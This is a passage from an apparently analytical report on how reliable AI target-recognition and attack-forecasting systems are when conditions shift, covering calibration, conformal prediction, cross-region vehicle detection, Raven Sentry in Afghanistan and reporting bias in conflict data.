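A recogniser can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If it were right a quarter of the time and gave every answer 25 percent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its scores would not help anyone pick out the correct answers. The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so evaluators often report the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy and is positive when a model is overconfident.

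Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, which had calibration errors of only 3 or 4 points on clean images. At the middle of five levels of synthetic sensor noise, seven had errors above 60 points, and average accuracy fell from 84 to 15 percent. Under cloud at the same level, accuracy fell to 34 percent. Nearly all the encoders became overconfident. Their ranking by calibration on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud, so a buyer would have had little reason to expect the best-calibrated model on a clean test to be the best in use.

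### Why a higher threshold would not have helped

Requiring a higher score for an alert would not remove the false alarms without also removing the correct answers in the example of 100 answers at 90 percent. A threshold of 80 percent removes none of the 75 errors, while a threshold of 95 percent removes all of them along with the 25 correct answers.

Real scores vary more than that. Even so, if they average 90 percent and none can exceed 100, fewer than half can be below 80. More than 50 of every 100 answers would therefore pass the threshold, and since only 25 are correct, more than 25 errors would pass.

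Confidence thresholds work when wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues checked this by discarding the least confident tenth of each model's answers, as a force might by sending doubtful cases to an analyst. This raised accuracy on clean images. The benefit shrank towards zero as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident encoders the remaining answers were slightly less accurate than the full set.

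### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers divide every raw score by a number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits the labels of images they held back from training. With T = 2, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the launcher label drops from 94 to 74 percent. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so it can't correct a wrong answer. With three labels, the top one always gets at least a third of the probability, so no value of T could bring the stated confidence down to 25 percent.

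The method assumes that the held-back images resemble those the model will be used on. If the Air Force had tuned T on oblique images, where the program performed well, it would presumably have found little to correct.

A small change of angle may not matter much. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared ways of correcting a model's confidence on radar images of military vehicles. The training images were taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees and the test images at 17 or 30. Temperature scaling gave the most consistent improvement. Two alternatives helped little or did harm, and with a tenth of the data, one of them had a calibration error of 30 points under one setting and 6 under another. Lee and Kim regard the shift between these training and test images as fairly modest.

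The method fails under larger shifts. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calibrated a model on printed and handwritten digits from two collections and tested it on a third. The model's calibration error was below 2 percent on the original collections and about 16 percent on the new one. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset and then added cloud. At the middle level of cloud, the average error of the satellite-trained encoders was 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after it. For the other encoders, it rose from 24.1 to 25.1.

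### Comparing several models

Another approach is to train several models, called an ensemble, and check whether they agree. If one gives 90 percent to launcher, another 90 percent to fuel truck and a third 90 percent to bus, their average is about a third for each, so the operator can see that none of the three answers is reliable. This works if the models make different mistakes on unfamiliar images.

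But models trained on the same images often pick up the same shortcut. Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained networks on the surroundings alone. The networks still picked the correct vehicle out of 40 types 63 percent of the time, because certain types tended to appear against certain backgrounds. A different kind of network, first trained on about 180,000 radar images, got 67.5 percent. Repeated training runs gave nearly the same results. Five such networks could easily agree on a wrong answer because they had all learned to link the same backgrounds with the same vehicles.

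The shortcut failed when the scene changed. Networks trained on full images from two simple scenes scored 97 percent in those scenes but 23 percent in three cluttered ones. Networks trained on the vehicle alone scored 31 percent in the cluttered scenes, so training on cropped targets removes one cause of the failure, but most of the failure remains.

Tests of ensembles have been discouraging. Lehmann and colleagues found that an ensemble of five classifiers removed some of the calibration error under moderate cloud but left most of it. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble cut the error by 2.6 points at the middle level of cloud but added 2.7 points at the highest. This was a weak version of the method because all five classifiers used the same encoder, and five separately trained encoders might disagree more. But *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which tested software for locating objects in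 three dimensions, found that ensembles calibrated poorly and lost accuracy even without a shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also cites earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that produces a range of possible functions rather than one. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6 to 10.8 points. A force choosing between the two would have to decide in advance which conditions it expected to meet most often.

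### Flagging unfamiliar images

Software that warns of unfamiliar imagery can also pick out single images and send them to a person. The older technique flagged any image that the recogniser classified with low confidence. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that this assumes unknown objects will get low confidence scores, but some deliberately altered images get high ones.

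Newer tools often examine the model's internal numbers as well. Six of the methods tested in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* judge one aerial image at a time, and their AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar images, the methods also flagged 83 to 88 percent of familiar ones. If 100 images in 1,000 were unfamiliar, an analyst would have to review at least 840 images to catch 95 of the unfamiliar ones.

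Some of the tools that test a whole batch of images could detect the shift from as few as 16. They can show a headquarters that a new sensor is producing unusual pictures, but not whether an operator should trust the recogniser's label for a single missile.

A detector has an easier job if its makers have images from the new area, even without labels. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, mixed such images with the training images and grouped them by the model's internal activity. Groups with few training images counted as unfamiliar, and a second classifier learned to recognise them. The results varied with the places and with what had changed:

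| Training data | New data | AUROC | Familiar images flagged when catching 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 | 37% |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey wildfire | 0.93 | 27% |
| Hurricane Matthew | Mexico earthquake | 0.94 | 19% |
| Nepal flooding | US Midwest flooding | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nine types of land cover | Highways, a tenth type | 0.56 | 88% |

The highway result is the most worrying for target recognition. The model had no label for highways, and the detector did little better than chance on them. The detector was nearly perfect on some other withheld types, such as lakes and seas. Detecting an unknown vehicle among known ones is probably more like detecting the highway than the sea, though nobody has tested that here.

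A model can label unfamiliar images correctly. In the six-method test, the classifier was right on 84 percent of the new collection, compared with 98 percent of the old one. In a new region every image may be unfamiliar, and a system that refers all unfamiliar images to an analyst would then save no work.

There is a simpler check for the Air Force's problem, because a force normally knows which sensor took an image and from what angle. Shaya proposes comparing the image's angle with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate label, and deferring to an analyst when the difference is large. The rule needs no extra training and does not use the confidence score. Shaya has not tested it, and it would miss changes that the sensor does not record, such as a new paint scheme or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

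### Returning several labels

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, say 90 percent. A simple version has three steps:

1. Take 99 labelled images that the model did not train on, and for each one subtract the confidence in its correct label from 1.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
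3. For each new image, keep every label for which 1 minus the confidence is no larger than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.97, the system keeps every label with a confidence of at least 3 percent. In the earlier example, it would return "launcher" and "fuel truck" and drop "bus". An operator would know that the software had not ruled out a fuel truck, which is easy to miss from the 94 percent figure alone. If the object is a crane, no set can contain the right answer, because the software has no label for cranes.

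The 90 percent guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, if the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Images drawn at random from the same population meet this condition. A new region usually breaks it, and a change in the base rate can too. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) resampled medical test images to change the share of each diagnosis, and coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, fell below its target.

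*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) tested the method across regions, using satellite images with 62 categories of land use. Prediction sets from models trained and calibrated in data-rich regions such as the Americas fell well short of 90 percent coverage elsewhere. In a second test, which estimated household wealth from satellite images, moving between urban and rural areas cut coverage to as low as about 60 percent.

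To address this, they build a set for each known region and combine them. The combined set reaches the target in each of those regions and in any mixture of them. Simple combination produces large sets, so they also developed a scoring method that made the sets about a third smaller in one group of simulations. Neither method covers a region unlike any mixture of the known ones.

In *Multi-source conformal prediction*, Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) match each image to the source region with the most similar examples, then use data from that region to calibrate a set of possible labels. On satellite images from five world regions, the set contained the correct label 88.6 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent, with weaker results in Asia and Europe. The median set had about seven of the 62 labels. All the test images came from the same five regions as the calibration images,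 so the result does not show how the method would perform in a new region.

Their method also assumes that images with the same features have the same chance of each label everywhere. That may be reasonable for a missile launcher, but it fails for a pickup truck when identical trucks usually belong to militias in one province and to farmers in the next.

### Checking a few local answers

Rescaling and conformal prediction work again if a force can obtain labelled images from the new conditions and recalibrate with them. The first few labels are the most useful. A recogniser with 25 percent accuracy would get about five of 20 images right, while one with 90 percent accuracy would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting five or fewer right. A team with 20 near-vertical images of known objects could therefore have found the Air Force's problem in an afternoon.

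But the calculation requires 20 separate looks. Twenty frames from one pass over one missile are closer to a single observation, since an error in the first will probably recur in the rest. The calculation also requires knowing what each object really was. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, which is why researchers have turned to artificial images. But Shaya warns that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, so passing a test on simulated missiles doesn't show that a recogniser works on real ones.

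## Vehicle detectors tested from one region to another

The Air Force's test did not isolate the effect of a new place, but an experiment with civilian photographs comes much closer. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained software to find cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand, then tested it on photographs of Utah. The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, which paid for the work.

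### From New Zealand to Utah

The New Zealand photographs show the district of Selwyn in December 2012, and the Utah photographs date from the same year. Both sets were taken from directly overhead, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground. The researchers cut them into tiles 14 metres across and marked the centre of each small vehicle. Because the date, resolution and viewpoint were so similar, the two sets differed mainly in the scene itself. The New Zealand vehicles were mostly on orderly urban roads, while Utah had sandy, rocky ground and many off-road vehicles. Cameras and lighting may also have differed.

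Vehicles were also rarer in Utah. About 0.7 percent of its training tiles contained one, compared with 1.3 percent in New Zealand and 6 percent in DOTA, the standard collection of aerial images the team used as a second source of training data.

The team tested four widely used detectors, and each scored at least 25.7 percentage points lower in Utah when trained on New Zealand images than when trained on Utah images. The test tiles came from a part of Utah that supplied no training images, so the Utah-trained detectors did not score higher simply by memorising the test area. But the test covered only that one part of Utah, and its 1,900 marked vehicles include some counted more than once because the tiles overlap.

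### The AP50 score

These scores are AP50, a common measure for detectors. It starts from the overlap between the box that the detector drew and the box in the labels:

overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

A detection counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. The evaluator ranks all detections by confidence, goes down the list and records the precision at each correct one. AP50 is the average of those precisions over all the real vehicles, with a zero for each vehicle the detector missed.

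A detector tested on four vehicles might make five detections that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is then 1 at the first correct detection, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The missed vehicle adds zero, so AP50 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 69 percent. Standard software smooths the calculation slightly.

Fang and colleagues had marked only the centre of each vehicle, so they drew a fixed-size square around each centre. In effect, a detection counted as correct if it was within 1.5 metres of that centre.

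AP50 depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size, so a badly calibrated detector can still have a high AP50. The share of alerts that are correct depends on the threshold an operator picks, so an AP50 of 70 percent does not mean that 70 percent of alerts are correct.

### Adapting a detector with few local labels

Retraining in the field, as Project Maven did, requires someone to label local examples. Domain adaptation is meant to work with fewer labels or none. *Deep Learning Based Domain Adaptation Methods in Remote Sensing* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches for overhead imagery. In adversarial learning, engineers train one network to predict which region an image came from, and train the detector until its internal numbers no longer reveal the region. In self-training, the detector labels images from the new region, and engineers retrain it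 on the labels that look reliable.

If vehicles are much rarer in the new region, training a detector to represent both regions alike may make vehicles harder to distinguish from the background. A detector that labels its own training data will train on wrong labels when it is confident and wrong. Fang and colleagues tested five methods that used no Utah labels, each with two training sources. In nine of the ten comparisons, the result was worse than with no adaptation.

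Their own method needs slightly more help. For each Utah image, someone records whether it contains a vehicle, without marking where. These weak labels are much quicker to produce than boxes. The method then has six steps:

1. Engineers fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, on photographs from both regions. Each caption names the region and mentions cars if there are any.
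2. The program generates new images of both regions. As it does so, it computes how strongly each patch of the image relates to the word "cars". These values form an attention map, which roughly shows where the cars are. Two extra learned words, one for cars and one for background, make the location clearer.
3. A detector trained on the real New Zealand photographs marks the cars in the generated New Zealand images.
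4. A second detector learns to find those cars from the attention maps alone.
5. The second detector marks the cars in the generated Utah images from their attention maps. The maps contain little colour or texture, so they differ less between regions than photographs do.
6. Engineers train a final detector on the generated Utah images and these marks, then test it on real Utah photographs.

Nobody has to draw a box in Utah. The AP50 scores on the Utah test tiles were as follows:

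| Detector | Trained on New Zealand | New Zealand, adapted | Trained on DOTA | DOTA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1% | 69.3% | 52.5% | 75.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| ViTDet | 55.7% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 67.1% |

Adaptation added between 4 and 23 percentage points. It added 6 to 16 points for the detectors trained on New Zealand, while training on fully labelled Utah images added at least 25.7. Each of these detectors therefore remained at least 9 points short of its locally trained counterpart, and YOLOv5 remained at least 20 points short.

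The choice of detector also mattered a good deal. YOLOv8 trained on DOTA scored 71.4 percent in Utah without adaptation, higher than YOLOv5 scored after adaptation from either source.

The method would be harder to use for military targets. The attention maps of vehicles parked close together overlap, so a column or a full vehicle park would be hard to label. Weak labeling also depends on a person being able to tell whether the target is in the image. This is easy for a car in Utah, but whether an image contains a hidden missile launcher may be what the analyst is trying to find out.

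### Choosing which local images to collect

A force with the budget for only a few thousand local labels has to decide where to collect them. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors*, much the same team looked for weak spots by testing nine detectors on 5,453 synthetic aerial images they had generated of nine kinds of scene. All nine detectors did poorly in urban scenes and seven did poorly in industrial ones. Two did poorly in deserts, including one trained on photographs from Utah, so training on a dry region doesn't guarantee good performance in deserts.

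The team then added about 2,000 real images from Miami, Los Angeles or Phoenix for each weak kind of scene, and scores rose by up to 13 points. When they instead added the same number of randomly chosen images to DOTA, two of the three types of detector got worse in most scenes. The team measured the gains on synthetic images, so they could be smaller on real photographs.

They also found a faster way to label, in which two general-purpose AI models proposed boxes and a person accepted or rejected each one. In earlier studies, accepting or rejecting a box took about a second, compared with 26 seconds to draw one. In the three sets of real photographs, the person rejected between 31 and 52 percent of the boxes. Someone who only accepts or rejects boxes can't add a vehicle that both models missed, so this kind of labelling has the same limitation as Maven's feedback button.

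### Average and worst-region accuracy

Utah was a single target region. When a test covers many regions, a good overall score can hide one where the model fails. For example, a model might get 75, 72, 70 and 68 percent right in four regions with 2,400 test images each, and 40 percent right in a fifth region with 400 images. Its accuracy over all 10,000 images is 70 percent. The plain average of the five regional figures is 65 percent, and worst-region accuracy, the lowest of the five, is 40 percent.

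The WILDS benchmarks, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, helped make such scores standard. In one of them, a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. According to Zhang and colleagues, this benchmark contains 523,846 images from 2002 to 2018 and divides the world into Asia, Europe, Africa, the Americas and Oceania. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used it to test a way of fine-tuning CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP did poorly on the benchmark before fine-tuning. Of the methods compared, the new one matched the best accuracy on familiar data and had the highest worst-region accuracy.

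Zhang and colleagues used countries rather than continents as regions because conditions vary so much within a continent. But smaller regions have fewer test images, and with 20 images a single mistake moves the score by five points. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of wildlife photographs, where some camera locations have only a few examples and one error can decide the worst score.

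An average can also hide poor accuracy on rare categories, and military targets are usually rare. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, accuracy outside the United States fell most steeply for the minor crops.

### Measuring whether errors cluster

A model's errors may concentrate in one valley or along one coast instead of following borders. In *GEOBS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) plot each test image as a point on a map, marked by whether the model got it right or wrong, and measure how far this map departs from one with no geographic pattern.

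One of their measures, spatial self-information, is high when the right and wrong answers cluster in a way that would be unlikely if someone had shuffled them among the points. Another, spatial relative entropy, cuts a neighbourhood into cells and compares each cell with the whole. If accuracy is p in the cell and q in the neighbourhood, then

divergence = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

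Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time across a neighbourhood, but 100 percent in the northern half and 60 percent in the southern half. The two halves' divergences from the overall accuracy are about 0.22 and 0.10, which average 0.16. If accuracy were 80 percent in both halves, the average would be zero. Wang and colleagues also divide neighbourhoods into rings and compass sectors, which can reveal errors that grow with distance or are concentrated in one direction.

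### Larger models and regional errors

Large pretrained models might be expected to work better in new regions than a detector trained on one district, because their training data covers far more of the world. The CLIP result supports this, at least when the model has been fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, general models have done badly on aerial images. Fang and colleagues tested three detectors that accept any object name as a prompt, and the best reached an AP50 of 18 percent in Utah. None of the six vision-language models they tested had a precision above 10 percent. Those models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now old.

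More recently, *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, November 2026) compared four decision language models with downloadable weights to specialised classifiers trained for each task. Decision language models return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. To measure how much errors clustered, the study used spatial self-information and subtracted the score that the same answers got after random shuffling. Without this correction, a model that is wrong nearly everywhere gets a high score regardless of where its errors fall.

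| | Everyday photographs | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, decision models | 62.8–64.4% | 35.4–42.7% |
| Accuracy, specialised classifier | 50.1% | 69.8% |
| Clustering, decision models | 19.5–28.2 | 354–370 |
| Clustering, specialised classifier | 5.9 | 333 |

On everyday photographs, the decision models were more accurate than the specialised classifier, but their errors were three to five times as clustered. Wongso and colleagues suggest that the web data behind these models may cover some regions much better than others. On satellite images, which are closer to military work, the decision models were much less accurate and their errors slightly more clustered. On one of two collections of species photographs, however, the decision models' errors were less clustered than the specialised classifier's.

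A model whose errors are more clustered by region can still be more accurate in the neglected region. For example, a model that is right 75 percent of the time in one region and 55 percent in another beats a model that is right 50 percent of the time in both. A model that gets 80 and 45 percent also averages more than 50 percent, but a force working in the second region would be better off with the 50 percent model. The force therefore needs the accuracy figure for its own region, and a clustering score can only indicate that the overall figure may be a poor substitute.

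Giving the model a location's coordinates does not help much. With coordinates but no image, the four decision models identified at most 4.4 percent of the satellite scenes correctly. But Wongso and colleagues raised satellite accuracy by about 4 to 6 points by multiplying the decision model's probabilities by those of a separate model that estimates what usually stands at a location. Armies should use this method carefully because it lowers the probability assigned to anything new to a place, such as a launcher in a field.

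The researchers also had six models, including two that can't be downloaded, rate the intelligence, morality and work ethic of residents at 2,000 locations. Every model gave lower ratings to residents of places with higher infant mortality, which is a sign of poverty. If a military staff asked such a model to rank districts by likely hostility, the model could rank them by poverty instead.

### Finding a vehicle and naming it

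A detector can fail in a new region by missing a vehicle or by mislabelling it. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) separated these two errors in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*. They took models trained on street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries and tested them on 10,547 images from six continents. For each real object, they recorded how well the model's best correctly labelled outline overlapped it, or zero if there was no such outline.

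Scores for people and cars were about the same everywhere, but scores for buses varied. The main model's average overlap for buses was 0.43 in Europe and 0.17 in Africa. Rescoring the results with cars, buses and trucks as one category raised the figures to 0.54 and 0.52. The model had outlined African buses almost as well as European ones but had often labeled them as cars. Many of the African buses were minibuses, which resemble large European cars and vans.

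Nair and colleagues conclude that naming errors are the main cause of the regional differences, but their figures support this only in part. Merging the categories removed 90 percent of the variation between continents for buses, 47 percent for riders, 39 percent for motorcycles, 37 percent for trucks and 10 percent for bicycles. In an older model, Mask R-CNN, merging always removed less than 30 percent. The African results also rest on just 154 images with 80 buses.

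Errors in locating vehicles can matter more in other tasks. Nair and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that locates cars in three dimensions performed 36 percent worse in the United States than in Germany, because American cars differ in size and shape.

Still, the bus result is worrying for target recognition, which depends on labelling vehicles correctly as military or civilian. A detector could locate a farmer's truck perfectly but label it a troop carrier. Nair and colleagues advise anyone who uses a model in a new region without adapting it to choose broader labels, such as "four-wheeler". That is sensible for a driving aid, but for an army it would remove the distinction between military and civilian that international humanitarian law requires, and a person would have to make that distinction from other evidence.

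### Synthetic camouflage and synthetic heat

Crews also change the appearance of military vehicles to hide them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether edited images can prepare a detector for this in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its mAP, averaged over the vehicle types and over overlap requirements of 0.5 and stricter, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

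The team then used an image-editing model to add foliage, netting or specialised military camouflage to the training photographs. When a quarter of the training images were synthetic, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering about 44 percent of the loss, and performance on uncamouflaged vehicles held steady. Adding plain black bars to the photographs raised the score to 62.6, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

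Realism mattered more for some disguises than for others. Edited foliage raised the score on foliage from 54.1 to 74.2. But the editing model rendered multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, poorly, and its images lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. Fine-tuning the editor on 14 pairs of images raised the score to 76.5, and using more synthetic images raised it to 79.8. A force therefore needs at least a few pictures of an unusual disguise before it can imitate it. Most of the test photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see but its type was hard to identify.

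Infrared cameras pose a harder problem because an ordinary photograph doesn't show which engines are warm. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained programs to turn colour drone images into infrared ones and tested the results on two unfamiliar collections of drone images. The first resembled the training data, but the images in the second were taken from much lower.

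| Images added from the new collection | Similar collection, mAP | Dissimilar collection, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour images turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Synthetic infrared, best single-image method | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Grey and synthetic infrared together | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The grey images contain no information about heat, yet they account for most of the gain on the similar collection. The detector evidently benefited from seeing the new roads, backgrounds and vehicle sizes. Synthetic heat added more where the collections differed more, but real infrared images still worked far better. One translation program lowered both scores because it sometimes moved the vehicles, so the old boxes no longer fitted. The method needs colour images from the new collection with a box around every vehicle, so a force avoids collecting infrared images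 but still has to label the colour ones.

### From civilian images to military targets

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors trained on civilian data work on military footage. The European group, which included TNO and several arms companies, ran eight families of detector on 3,316 video frames from military recordings in France and Norway. The vehicles included Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, cars and vans. The footage had never been public, so no detector could have been trained on it.

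Larger versions of the detectors generally did better, but the best overall AP50 was only 29.3 percent. Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised one detector's score from 17.5 to 27.1 percent on aerial frames but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 percent on frames filmed from the ground. The scores are low partly because some detectors left the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank, which made the overlap with the labeled box too small to count. Such a box would probably still have been good enough for an operator. Liezenga and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on military footage is still necessary.

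The test can't isolate the effect of region, because all the aerial frames came from France and all the ground frames from Norway. It also combined military and civilian vehicles into one category, since the civilian training data had no label for tanks.

The other vehicle tests also did not measure how often a detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in an unfamiliar region. Fang and colleagues used a single label for small vehicles, Eker and colleagues used one for all vehicles, and Stein and colleagues distinguished 15 types, all of them military. To measure this error, a force would have to collect and label ordinary local traffic, including minibuses, farm trucks and ambulances, as carefully as enemy armour.

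## Raven Sentry and the forecasting of attacks in Afghanistan

Raven Sentry, which US forces in Afghanistan built and used between 2019 and 2021, was meant to forecast insurgent attacks. This is harder than recognising a vehicle that is already in an image, but the model could learn from years of attacks in the same country where analysts would use it. Project Maven's team lacked that advantage in Somalia.

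The main account of Raven Sentry is Colonel Thomas Spahr's 2024 article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Spahr had served on the intelligence staff in Afghanistan. As American troops left, the headquarters was losing many of the people and bases that had supplied its warnings. To make up for some of the loss, a small group of intelligence officers turned to unclassified material, including weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. The model was trained on records of past attacks.

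In outline, a model of this kind learns from a table in which each row describes one place over one period and the last column, the label, records whether an attack followed. Spahr reports that attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30 percent illuminated and it was not raining. Some attacks occurred in the same places and seasons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s.

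Analysts helped choose Raven Sentry's warning signs and weighed its alerts against other intelligence. The system ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, so nobody could keep testing it against later attacks.

### What the 70 percent counts

By October 2020 Raven Sentry had reached an accuracy of about 70 percent. This is usually taken to mean that when the system put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90 percent, an attack followed about 70 percent of the time. According to Spahr, human analysts did about as well but took much longer.

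On that reading, the strongest warnings were overconfident by 10 to 20 points, a modest error compared with the roughly 65 points for the Air Force's target recogniser. But the figure excludes weaker warnings and attacks that came without any warning. If 70 of 100 strong warnings came true, the system predicted 70 percent of attacks if insurgents carried out 100 in that time, but only 7 percent if they carried out 1,000.

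A reader would also need the base rate, which for forecasts depends on how much time and ground each warning covers. Suppose a town has a 10 percent chance of an attack on any given day, independent of the day before. The chance of at least one attack over n days is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of at least one attack in that town is 19 percent over two days and about 72 percent over twelve. Twelve-day warnings issued at random for the town would therefore match Raven Sentry's 70 percent without using any data, whereas 70 percent would be impressive for two-day warnings. The area covered also matters, since a warning for a whole province is much more likely to come true than one for a single police post.

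Warnings can also prevent the attacks they predict. If a garrison reinforces a checkpoint after an alert and the insurgents call off the attack, the alert counts as a false alarm even though it was useful. The true precision could therefore be higher than 70 percent. Comparing places where commanders acted on warnings with similar places where they did not would help settle this, but few commanders would agree to ignore warnings for a study.

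Probasco and colleagues argue that forecasts of attacks and uprisings need more scrutiny than most decision support, because people's choices don't follow well-understood physical laws. Even weather, which does follow such laws, can be forecast reliably only about a week ahead. They suggest that software should report past frequencies instead of predictions. For example, it would show that unrest followed within some number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with certain indicators, not that there is a 90 percent chance of an uprising. The advice suits Afghanistan, where there were many past cases to count, but in a country with few recorded attacks, the software would have little data from which to calculate a frequency.

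### What would carry over to another country

Officers in another country could use the same method of choosing plausible warning signs, gathering public data and comparing them with past attacks. The relationships that the Afghan model learned would be much less useful there. For example, a threshold of 4°C separates the seasons in the Afghan mountains, but in most of Somalia the temperature is nearly always above it. A new model would also have to learn the country's staging areas and local anniversaries from attacks there.

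A force without its own records would probably turn to public datasets. One of the most widely used, Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), compiles political violence and protests from news reports, aid groups and governments. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) treats it as a record of reported events, not a census, and lists media density, networks of sources, population and political visibility among the things that affect coverage. African countries with larger populations tended to have more recorded events, with a correlation of 0.59, but this doesn't show how much of the increase came from more violence and how much from more witnesses and reporters.

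News bureaus in war zones usually have few staff, and reporters find it easier to reach witnesses near major political centres. People in villages without a phone signal also have trouble telling anyone about a raid.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared a military dataset containing almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with international news reports, and found that attacks were more likely to be reported where there was mobile phone coverage. Phone coverage also appeared to increase insurgent violence in the news data, but this effect disappeared in the military data. The apparent increase was mainly the result of more attacks being reported.

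Weidmann also proposed a check for places that have no military dataset. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, while a minor one may go unreported without a signal. If phones seem to increase small attacks but not large ones, the apparent effect is probably due to reporting. When Weidmann applied the check to an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa, it indicated reporting bias. That result is disputed, because reruns that ordered events of equal severity differently showed no sign of the bias.

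Even reported attacks may appear in the wrong place. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Weidmann describes a companion study of 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009. He matched each clash in the military database, which used GPS, with its entry in a dataset drawn from international news. Only about half of the news entries were within 15 kilometres of the true location, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half of the cases, and the news reports did not systematically exaggerate or understate them.

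An error of 15 kilometres in an attack's recorded location hardly matters when comparing countries, but in a system like Raven Sentry it could place the attack in the next valley and match it with the wrong satellite images and perhaps the wrong weather data.

### How silence can look like calm

A hypothetical district has 20 attacks in March, and reporters learn of half of them. In April insurgents destroy the phone mast. Attacks double to 40, but reporters learn of only a tenth. The public record therefore shows attacks falling by 60 percent, from 10 to 4.

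A model trained on such records may learn that violence tends to drop when phone masts go down. Testing it on more of the same data won't expose the mistake, because if the model forecasts a quiet May and nobody reports that month's attacks, the evaluator marks the forecast as correct. This makes the mistake harder to find than a detector's false alarm. A planner who trusted the forecast might send a convoy down the road or move a garrison elsewhere.

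Comparing two independent records gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose the press reports 60 attacks in a province, patrols report 50, and 20 appear in both lists. The press therefore reported 40 percent of the attacks that patrols recorded. If it reported the same share of all attacks, the total was about 150, although the two lists together contain only 90. The true number is probably higher, because reporters and patrols tend to avoid the same remote valleys. A force can at least mark those valleys as unknown on its maps, rather than colouring them the same as peaceful ones.

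### Conflict forecasts by language models

Large language models may not make up for missing local records, because their training text also covers wars unevenly. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared the number of English-language news articles with the number of events in ACLED for 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel 63.9, and Nemkova puts the gap at 224-fold. Ukraine was in the middle, at 4.2, because it had 1.1 million articles but also more than 266,000 recorded events.

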